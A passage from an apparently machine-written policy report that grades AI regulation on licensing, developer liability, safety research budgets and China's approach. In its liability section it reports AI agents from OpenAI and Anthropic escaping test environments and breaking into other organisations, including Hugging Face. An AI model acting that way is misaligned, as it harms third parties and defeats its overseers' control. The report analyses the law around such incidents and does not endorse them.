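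This limits what an American licence can achieve, but a few months still help the people who have to patch software or prepare hospitals. The objection is also a reason to check models before release, because a shutdown order can stop a model that runs on its developer's computers but not one whose weights thousands of people have already copied. The only way to halt an open model is to refuse permission to publish it.

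### Why licensing waited until 2026

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. By the time the Washington think tank CSIS published *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government was opposing states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and international meetings had turned from safety to investment. State legislators had also seen SB 1047 fail even though it did not require licensing.

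The strongest federal bill of 2025 did not require licensing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text reproduced by Congress.wiki includes licensing requirements only among the measures that a later plan to Congress should recommend.

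*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Trump officials had spent months dismissing such risks. The summer's incidents then gave legislators examples that didn't depend on forecasts, and Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

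Congress still lacks the votes for a strict law. Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. This Congress's bills will also lapse in January, so California may well act first.

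### Grades

| | Safety cases | Licensing | Power to restrict or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only |
| US states | No action | No action | Proposed only |
| European Union | Binding but narrower | No action | Binding but narrower |
| United Kingdom | No action | No action | No action |
| Developers | Voluntary | No grade | No grade |

The federal grade for safety cases is based on MONITOR, which would put the burden of proof on developers by requiring them to get approval before release. The states' grade of "proposed only" is based on SB 1047, because the Californian report isn't yet a bill. The EU's grade for safety cases is generous, since the Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, and only the Code calls for them to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable.

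Britain's grades are harsh for a country whose institute did much of the research on safety cases, but no British law or official scheme calls for developers to submit one. The power to stop a model is also still on the Commons committee's list of gaps.

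## Developer liability

A government that can't halt a model has to rely mostly on the courts, which deal with developers after harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues wanted the threat of a lawsuit to be clear enough to change how companies behave beforehand. They asked regulators to clarify what existing liability law requires, and to make developers and owners answer in law when a model does damage that they could have "reasonably foreseen and prevented". That responsibility would extend to the foreseeable results of releasing a powerful system "whose behavior they cannot predict".

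In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with a similar standard, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. By early December 2026 Congress had produced only drafts and bills, the EU had dropped one liability directive and kept another, and California's attorney general was suing OpenAI under laws that weren't written for AI.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Someone who has suffered harm can usually bring one of three kinds of claim.

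- *Negligence.* She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused her loss. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is negligent.
- *Strict liability.* She doesn't have to show carelessness. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, so a demolition firm pays for the neighbours' broken windows however careful it was.
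- *Product liability.* The maker pays for harm from a defective product, whether the defect lies in the manufacture, the design or a missing warning. Many American courts make a plaintiff who attacks the design show that a safer one was feasible, which brings back much of the question of care.

The scientists' standard is closest to negligence, because it depends on what a developer could have foreseen and prevented. But the clause on unpredictable systems removes the common defence that nobody could have known an agent would do a particular thing. Under the scientists' wording, a developer may be liable for releasing a powerful system if it knew it couldn't predict what the system would do.

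How strict this standard is depends on how courts interpret "prevented". A developer can prevent almost any harm by not deploying the model. If a court counted that as prevention, the standard would come close to strict liability for the least predictable systems. If the court asked only whether reasonable safeguards would have worked, the standard would remain a negligence rule.

The scientists also wanted governments to hold developers liable if their safety claims "are later falsified". That resembles a warranty, where a seller pays if a guarantee turns out to be wrong, even if he believed it.

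### SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the *Science* paper. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own. Besides following the rules on shutdown and incident reports, developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could cause such harms, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and take reasonable care to prevent the harms.

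Earlier versions of California's SB 1047 asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, made false statements to the state punishable as perjury, and let the attorney general seek penalties before anyone was hurt. Anthropic argued in July 2024 that the state should deter bad outcomes rather than police a company's practices before any harm had occurred. In August an Assembly committee accepted much of this argument. The attorney general could now seek the main penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, or theft of or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Otherwise he could only ask a court to order the company to comply. The committee also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the perjury clause and a planned new agency.

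The amendments turned a rule resembling a safety case into a negligence rule. Wiener argued that victims could already sue careless developers under existing law. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but courts would have weighed the quality of a developer's safety plan against those of its rivals. The state could have collected up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for a repeated violation.

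OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. Elon Musk backed the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic wrote after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

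Scientists also disagreed about the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it in a joint letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it. So did Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, whose image database helped start the deep-learning boom.

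They disagreed partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about whom the law should hold responsible. Ng compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. Li worried that developers would stop publishing model weights, which universities rely on, if they were held responsible for what others did with them. The final bill partly addressed this by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on a large enough modification responsible for the modified model. The motor analogy also has a weakness, because a model, unlike a motor, may be able to explain how to build a bomb, and its developer needs to test for that.

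Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for sensitive decisions, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not reject liability as such. His objection about small models was a reason to extend the bill to them, and the law he signed a year later also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

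### What SB 53 kept

Newsom appointed a panel of experts, co-led by Li, which favoured transparency in its June 2025 report. Wiener then rebuilt his other bill, SB 53, around transparency, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
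| Safety plan | Required | Required for large developers, who must publish it |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Shutdown capability and yearly audits | Required | Dropped |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Penalty without harm or imminent danger | Mostly no | Yes |

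SB 53 is stricter in the last respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report before anyone is hurt. But the maximum penalty per violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company just above the law's $500 million threshold for large developers. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million.

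New York also reduced its penalties. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down to $1 million and $3 million, and the final law resembles California's. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and adds yearly audits, so its penalties punish developers for breaking procedures. Like other state fines, they don't compensate people harmed by a model.

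California did pass one rule on liability itself. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is the closest any American law has come to the scientists' clause on unpredictable systems, and it applies to models of every size. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that their system didn't cause it.

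### The European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. Victims would still have had to prove that the developer or user was at fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did, and could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that autumn. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on 27 sets of national law.

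The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in force, and member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful. Courts can order the disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

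In that sense the directive goes further than the scientists asked, but it covers much less. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss of private data. A maker can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. That defence could matter a great deal for systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. The directive also doesn't help the victims of a model that its developer never put on the market.

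### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a plaintiff could base a claim on defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty or strict liability. Contracts could not waive these rights. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which may be unfair according to the same analysis. It would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out.

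Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft goes further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would cover financial and reputational harm as well as physical damage, and victims of a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to show that a better one existed. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu reported on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). This matters because most victims of the summer's incidents were not customers of the AI company.

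Senators of both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The federal anti-hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent breaks into a system without instructions.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Negotiators had not yet settled what would count as reasonable, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump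 said at the time that existing powers were enough. The talks later stalled.

The SAFE AI Act would impose liability for some of what models do and fines for breaking its rules. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could keep stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Senate proposal, by contrast, would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws on AI risks. If Congress did that and then set a vague federal duty, developers might face less legal risk than before.

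Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would limit developers' liability directly. It combines what VentureBeat (2025) called a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how models are trained and specified. The shield would cover mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, but would not protect reckless developers. This approach has some merit where a trained professional can check the model's answer, but it would be a bad one for agents that act without anyone checking.

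### Lawsuits and investigations under existing law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His argument is close to the scientists' standard, but he is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the old doctrine of public nuisance, which lets a government act against conduct that endangers the community.

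California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If a court counted each of those 80 times as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements or the people they reached, but the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

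OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations, but that doesn't excuse carelessness by OpenAI, which had noticed irregular activity two months before the attack. Its better argument is that its agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Under the scientists' standard, that argument would carry less weight because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking skills with the filters off.

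Bonta's public nuisance theory is legally uncertain. Californian counties sued lead paint makers on the same theory and settled for $305 million in 2019, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in a case against an opioid manufacturer. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested any of the allegations.

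At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT to children and adults, and British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the gunman's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A woman whose photographs xAI's chatbot turned into sexual images has sued for negligence, defective design and public nuisance, among other claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). If courts treat a chatbot as a product in such cases, later victims of more dangerous systems will find it easier to sue.

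The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is reviewing whether and how existing liability law can hold AI companies to account. The scientists asked regulators for nearly the same thing, to clarify responsibilities under existing law. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he is more likely to favour enforcing existing laws than writing new ones.

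No court can enforce the White House Accord, but it could affect lawsuits by shaping what counts as reasonable care. Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, so a plaintiff could point out that a developer had promised to hire an external auditor and never did. A developer that did everything in the accord would use that as a defence, but it could still lose. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most of the industry did without them.

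### A damaged server under each rule

A Californian developer tests an unreleased agent. The agent gets onto the internet and wipes the servers of a hosting company, which spends $3 million on repairs and loses customers. One of those customers loses her family photographs.

| Rule | Can the hosting company sue? | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in California | Yes | The developer took too little care and this caused the damage; courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses |
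| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Only if a court accepts that such testing is unusually dangerous | The test caused the damage |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No; the attorney general could | The developer broke a duty, and this damaged property |
| SB 53 | No; the attorney general could | The developer broke its published framework or another duty under the law |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Yes, under national law | The developer was at fault; the court might presume that the fault led to the agent's behaviour |
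| EU Product Liability Directive | No; the customer could if the model were on the market | A defect, the loss and the link between them, with help from presumptions |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Probably, since it covers harm to businesses | One of the bill's grounds, such as a feasible safer design |
| The scientists' standard | Yes | The developer could have foreseen and prevented such harm, though not necessarily this attack |

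In California, a negligence claim is the hosting company's best legal option today. AB 316 bars the developer from blaming the agent as a defense. But the company first has to find out whose agent it was, and Hugging Face learned this only because OpenAI investigated itself. The developer also holds most of the evidence.

### The economic argument and its limits

Liability makes the people who know most about a risk pay for the harm it causes. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act argue in a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee that without liability, "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions". For example, a safeguard that costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5% prevents $50 million in expected damage. A developer liable for the disaster has a reason to buy the safeguard, even if no official has thought of it. Liability can also cover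 models that a company uses only internally, which most rules on release do not.

A developer that can't pay the full damages has less reason to prevent the harm. A company with $2 billion can lose no more than that, so the same safeguard saves it only $10 million on average and isn't worth buying. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The richest developers could probably survive a $10 billion judgment, but no company could pay for a pandemic, and after the worst outcomes there might be no court left to award damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer ran a risk of catastrophe, and that developers be required to carry insurance. Both measures would make companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

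Proving causation is another obstacle. If a terrorist consults three chatbots, a textbook and a chemist, it is hard to show which of them made the attack possible. The withdrawn European directive would have helped with part of this by letting courts presume causation in some cases, but such a presumption can also make a developer pay for harm that its model did not cause. Requiring developers to keep logs and report incidents would produce better evidence.

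Developers who publish model weights worry most about liability, because they can't monitor or recall a copy. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked how to avoid stifling research and whether researchers should have safe harbours. Europe exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The exemption is sensible for small models. But if tests show that a model can help make a pathogen, misuse is foreseeable, and a law that discourages publishing it does what the scientists intended.

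Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected more broadly that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. A vague standard would probably make cautious companies drop useful products, which is a reason to define reasonable care clearly. The scientists asked regulators to do this, but by December 2026 no regulator had done so for frontier models.

### Grades

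| | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Proposed only | The AI LEAD Act and later drafts |
| US states | Binding but narrower | California's AB 316 and the penalties in SB 53 |
| European Union | Binding but narrower; the AI Liability Directive is graded proposed only, withdrawn | The revised Product Liability Directive |
| United Kingdom | No action | No new liability rule for AI since 2023 |
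| Developers | No grade | Only legislators and courts can impose liability |

The grades cover only what governments have done since 2023, so they leave out ordinary negligence law, which already applies to careless developers in Britain and every American state. The states' grade would have been "binding as recommended" if SB 1047 had become law with a right for victims to sue. If Bonta wins, the grade may understate what Californian law can do, but if he loses, the state will be left with penalties that a frontier developer can easily afford.

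## One third of AI research budgets for safety

Liability can motivate developers to use safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues thought that many of the necessary methods didn't exist yet and that building bigger models wouldn't produce them. They therefore called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use.

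AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so it is hard to check what share of their research budgets it receives. The most direct figure, from Anthropic, is about 6% of the company's research compute, and it covers a single week.

### What would count

The 2024 paper lists nine areas of research. Five would make AI systems more reliable: overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers, keeping them predictable in new situations, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, and studying failures so far known only from theory or the laboratory. The other four are testing for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model is inclined to use them, assessing risks to society, and defending against attacks that use AI.

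It's unclear from the list whether training a model to follow instructions counts as safety work. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop RLHF, and developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But it also turned raw language models into products like ChatGPT, so a developer that counted all of it as safety would be including money it would have spent anyway. The Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies classifies RLHF as "immediate product safety", separate from forward-looking research. I think the scientists' reasoning supports this distinction, since they wanted work on problems that companies were neglecting.

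Monitoring is another doubtful case. OpenAI's monitors add about 20% to the compute its agents use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so they account for about a sixth of the total. A company that monitored all its research this way and counted the cost as safety spending would reach half of the recommended third without funding any safety research.

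In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to account for how companies use their chips. Each company would log every job, recording the chip-hours, chip type, user and model. It would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. They concede that a company could cheat the basic version, but think extra checks would let auditors keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to mislead them. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could easily tell a company that spends a third on safety from one that spends 6%, but could hardly tell 6% from nothing.

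### How small the field is

The scientists cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put the figure at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. Publication counts are a weak guide to spending, because a theoretical paper may cost a few months' salary while a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have more reason to keep a profitable training method secret than a safety result, so publications probably overstate the share of company spending that goes to safety.

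### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, three months before the scientists' preprint, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team, under chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would lead the four-year effort. Of the developers' promises, this came closest to what the scientists would ask for.

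The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its share of compute never came close to 20%. The New Yorker later put the share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Leike said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by August, including John Schulman, one of its founders.

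OpenAI later told US senators that it had meant the 20% of compute for safety work across the company. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which introduced the compute and the new team together. The broader interpretation also makes the pledge much easier to keep, because routine safety tests of ChatGPT would count towards it.

The pledge was badly drafted. According to Quartz, one source said that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. And 20% of the compute "secured to date" is a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as the company's total compute grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in 2023 and gave 20 of them to safety every year. If its compute tripled annually, the rate at which the scientists said investment in training the most advanced models was growing, those 20 units would be about 7% of the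 total in the second year and 0.7% in the fourth. To avoid this, a pledge of a third would need to apply to each year's budget, as the scientists' wording implies.

### What developers disclose now

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and automated alignment research, but gave no headcount. Anthropic and Meta also named teams but gave no headcounts. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported more than ten people, all working on product safety such as blocking jailbreaks. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

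Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) proposed that developers regularly report how they divide their compute, and gave the company's own figures. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

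News reports disagree about a second figure, 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes gives it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Reports also differ on what Anthropic counted as safety. Business Today refers to "safety work", but Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, refers to "safety monitoring". If Ghaffary is right, Anthropic spent less on safety research than the 6% figure suggests.

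Anthropic called its estimates conservative and said that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Both points suggest that safety's true share of its spending is above 6%.

### One developer's third

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That is more than it spent in all of 2025. Doubling the half-year figure gives $17.9 billion a year. Part of that pays for serving customers, and the share spent on research has to be guessed, so the table uses three possible shares.

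| Research share of compute spending (assumed) | Research compute per year | One third of it | Safety at 6% | Safety at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.27 billion | $0.54 billion |
| 50% | $9.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.54 billion | $1.07 billion |
| 75% | $13.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.81 billion | $1.61 billion |

The guess changes the sums but not the ratio. If safety's share is 6%, Anthropic would need about five and a half times as much safety compute to reach a third, and if it is 12%, nearly three times as much.

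The table leaves out salaries, which matter more in safety research. In the middle row, salaries could raise safety's share to a third only if Anthropic paid its researchers about $3.7 billion a year and all of them worked on safety. Anthropic therefore almost certainly spends much less than a third, even though one week in July is weak evidence for an annual estimate. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies for safety, but the others don't necessarily spend a smaller share.

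### Public and charitable money

Public funders have started small programmes. In May 2024, the week the *Science* paper came out, the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. The institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined. That is about $36 million, or what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 18 hours in the first half of 2026. In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, partly with philanthropic money. None of these programmes commits a government to spending a set share of its AI research budget on safety.

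Much larger sums are available from bodies attached to the developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation had initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes safety research. The foundation promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year but, according to OpenAI, gave no separate figure for safety. Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The stake would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic went public at $2 trillion, the top of the range in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic's examples of how the fund could be used were donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs.

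This donation could become the world's largest source of money for safety research, but it wouldn't change the companies' own research budgets. The scientists wanted safety to grow along with capabilities, and a donation doesn't tie the two together.

### Laws, bills and newer proposals

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act don't require a set share of spending to go to safety. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because signatories promise to give "appropriate resources", including money and compute, to the people who manage systemic risks. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on safe and ethical AI, but the cluster needs money from the legislature. The federal bills of late 2026 concentrate on testing models and stopping dangerous ones.

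Outside legislatures, campaigners have revived the idea, but they now mostly want to divide compute instead of money, and often to cap capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, a company that now spends 66% of its compute on capability research would cut that to 20%. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less ambitious version in which companies would commit 25% of compute to safety once models reach a set score on a capability index. This proposal combines the scientists' idea of a share for safety with their idea of automatic triggers.

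### Is a share a good target?

The usual objection to requiring a fixed share is that it rewards spending, whatever the spending achieves. A company could reach a third by relabelling product work or by buying chips its safety researchers don't need. Good researchers may be scarcer than money, in which case doubling a budget in a year would mostly raise salaries. The figure of one third is also arbitrary, since nobody knows the right amount.

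Relabelling is the most serious of these problems, but regulators have dealt with something similar before. Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, or pay customers rebates. Officials had to write detailed rules on which activities counted, and insurers had an incentive to dispute them. The rule works anyway because regulators can inspect insurers' accounts. A similar rule for AI developers would require them to accept the same kind of inspection.

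*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested, committing to a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, except when the safety work also makes models more capable. RLHF is that kind of work, so a badly drawn boundary between safety and capability research would do the most damage there.

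Gan also found that developers could take compute for safety research from what they use to serve customers, especially early on, without delaying new capabilities. Compared with full-speed development, this cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured, so they are better evidence about where to take the compute from than about how much the risk would fall.

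I think the objections justify a strict definition and a review of the number every few years, but they don't justify having no target, because 6% is so far from a third that precision hardly matters yet.

### Why transparency rules went further

The main reason is cost. A developer can comply with a transparency law largely by publishing documents it already writes. To spend one third of its AI research budget on safety, Anthropic would have to move about $2.4 billion a year from other work, based on the middle row of the table. A rival that didn't do the same could spend the money on a better model or cheaper service.

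Developers also shaped the agenda. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks governments to require risk reports, independent evaluators and better security, all of which it already had or was planning. Mowshowitz (2026, cited earlier as thezvi) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which a company seeking investors has an obvious motive to do. OpenAI's experience probably also discouraged other companies from naming a number, since journalists could compare its 20% pledge with what the team received.

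Legislators lacked an agreed definition of safety research and a baseline for what companies were spending on it. They could copy what companies had already promised on safety frameworks and incident reports, but not on research budgets. The scientists later gave the one-third proposal less prominence, and it isn't among the priorities of the 2026 paper on automated AI research that some of them co-wrote.

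### Grades

Most developers and several governments spend something on safety research, so only a commitment to a share counts here.

| | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No action | Grants, but no share |
| US states | No action | CalCompute has no safety share |
| European Union | No action | The Code's "appropriate resources" sets no share |
| United Kingdom | No action | Grants, but no share |
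| Developers | Voluntary, withdrawn | OpenAI's 20% pledge, whose team it disbanded |

Britain's grade is harsh, because its institute funds research that the scientists wanted. The developers' grade would be simply "voluntary" if OpenAI could show that its safety work as a whole received the 20%. Anthropic's 6% doesn't affect the grade, because the company published a measurement and made no promise about next year's share.

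## Uptake in China

China does not require anyone to spend a fixed share of AI budgets on safety either. But it has gone further than the United States or Britain on testing before release and on the power to withdraw products, because a company must file a generative AI service with the state before offering it to the public. Officials use this power mostly to control what chatbots write. Chinese policy documents also describe the dangers that worry the scientists, sometimes in nearly the same words, but most of these documents are non-binding guidance.

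### The paper's Chinese authors

The 2024 paper had twenty-five authors, four of whom worked in China. Andrew Yao is dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to his profile at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is a chair professor at Tsinghua. Lan Xue, a policy scholar, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao chairs that institute's academic committee, and Zhang is a member. Qiqi Gao is a political scientist at the East China University of Political Science and Law.

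Xue has the clearest official role. In 2019 he became chair of an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. The committee's 2021 ethical norms already stated that people must be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control. Yao's influence is less formal. In June 2024, three weeks after the paper came out, President Xi Jinping publicly replied to a letter from Yao, but the reply was about Yao's teaching and research.

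Tsinghua published a Chinese translation of the paper by Bengio and colleagues alongside the English text, and the Chinese is milder in places. The English calls for regulators to mandate whistleblower protection, incident reporting, registration and monitoring, but the Chinese version of that sentence omits the first two. Where the English calls for governments to be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, the Chinese has "manage". These differences may be mistakes, since the translation keeps equally sensitive demands, such as halting development.

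### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang founded the dialogues with Bengio and Stuart Russell. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings.

| Meeting | Host | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
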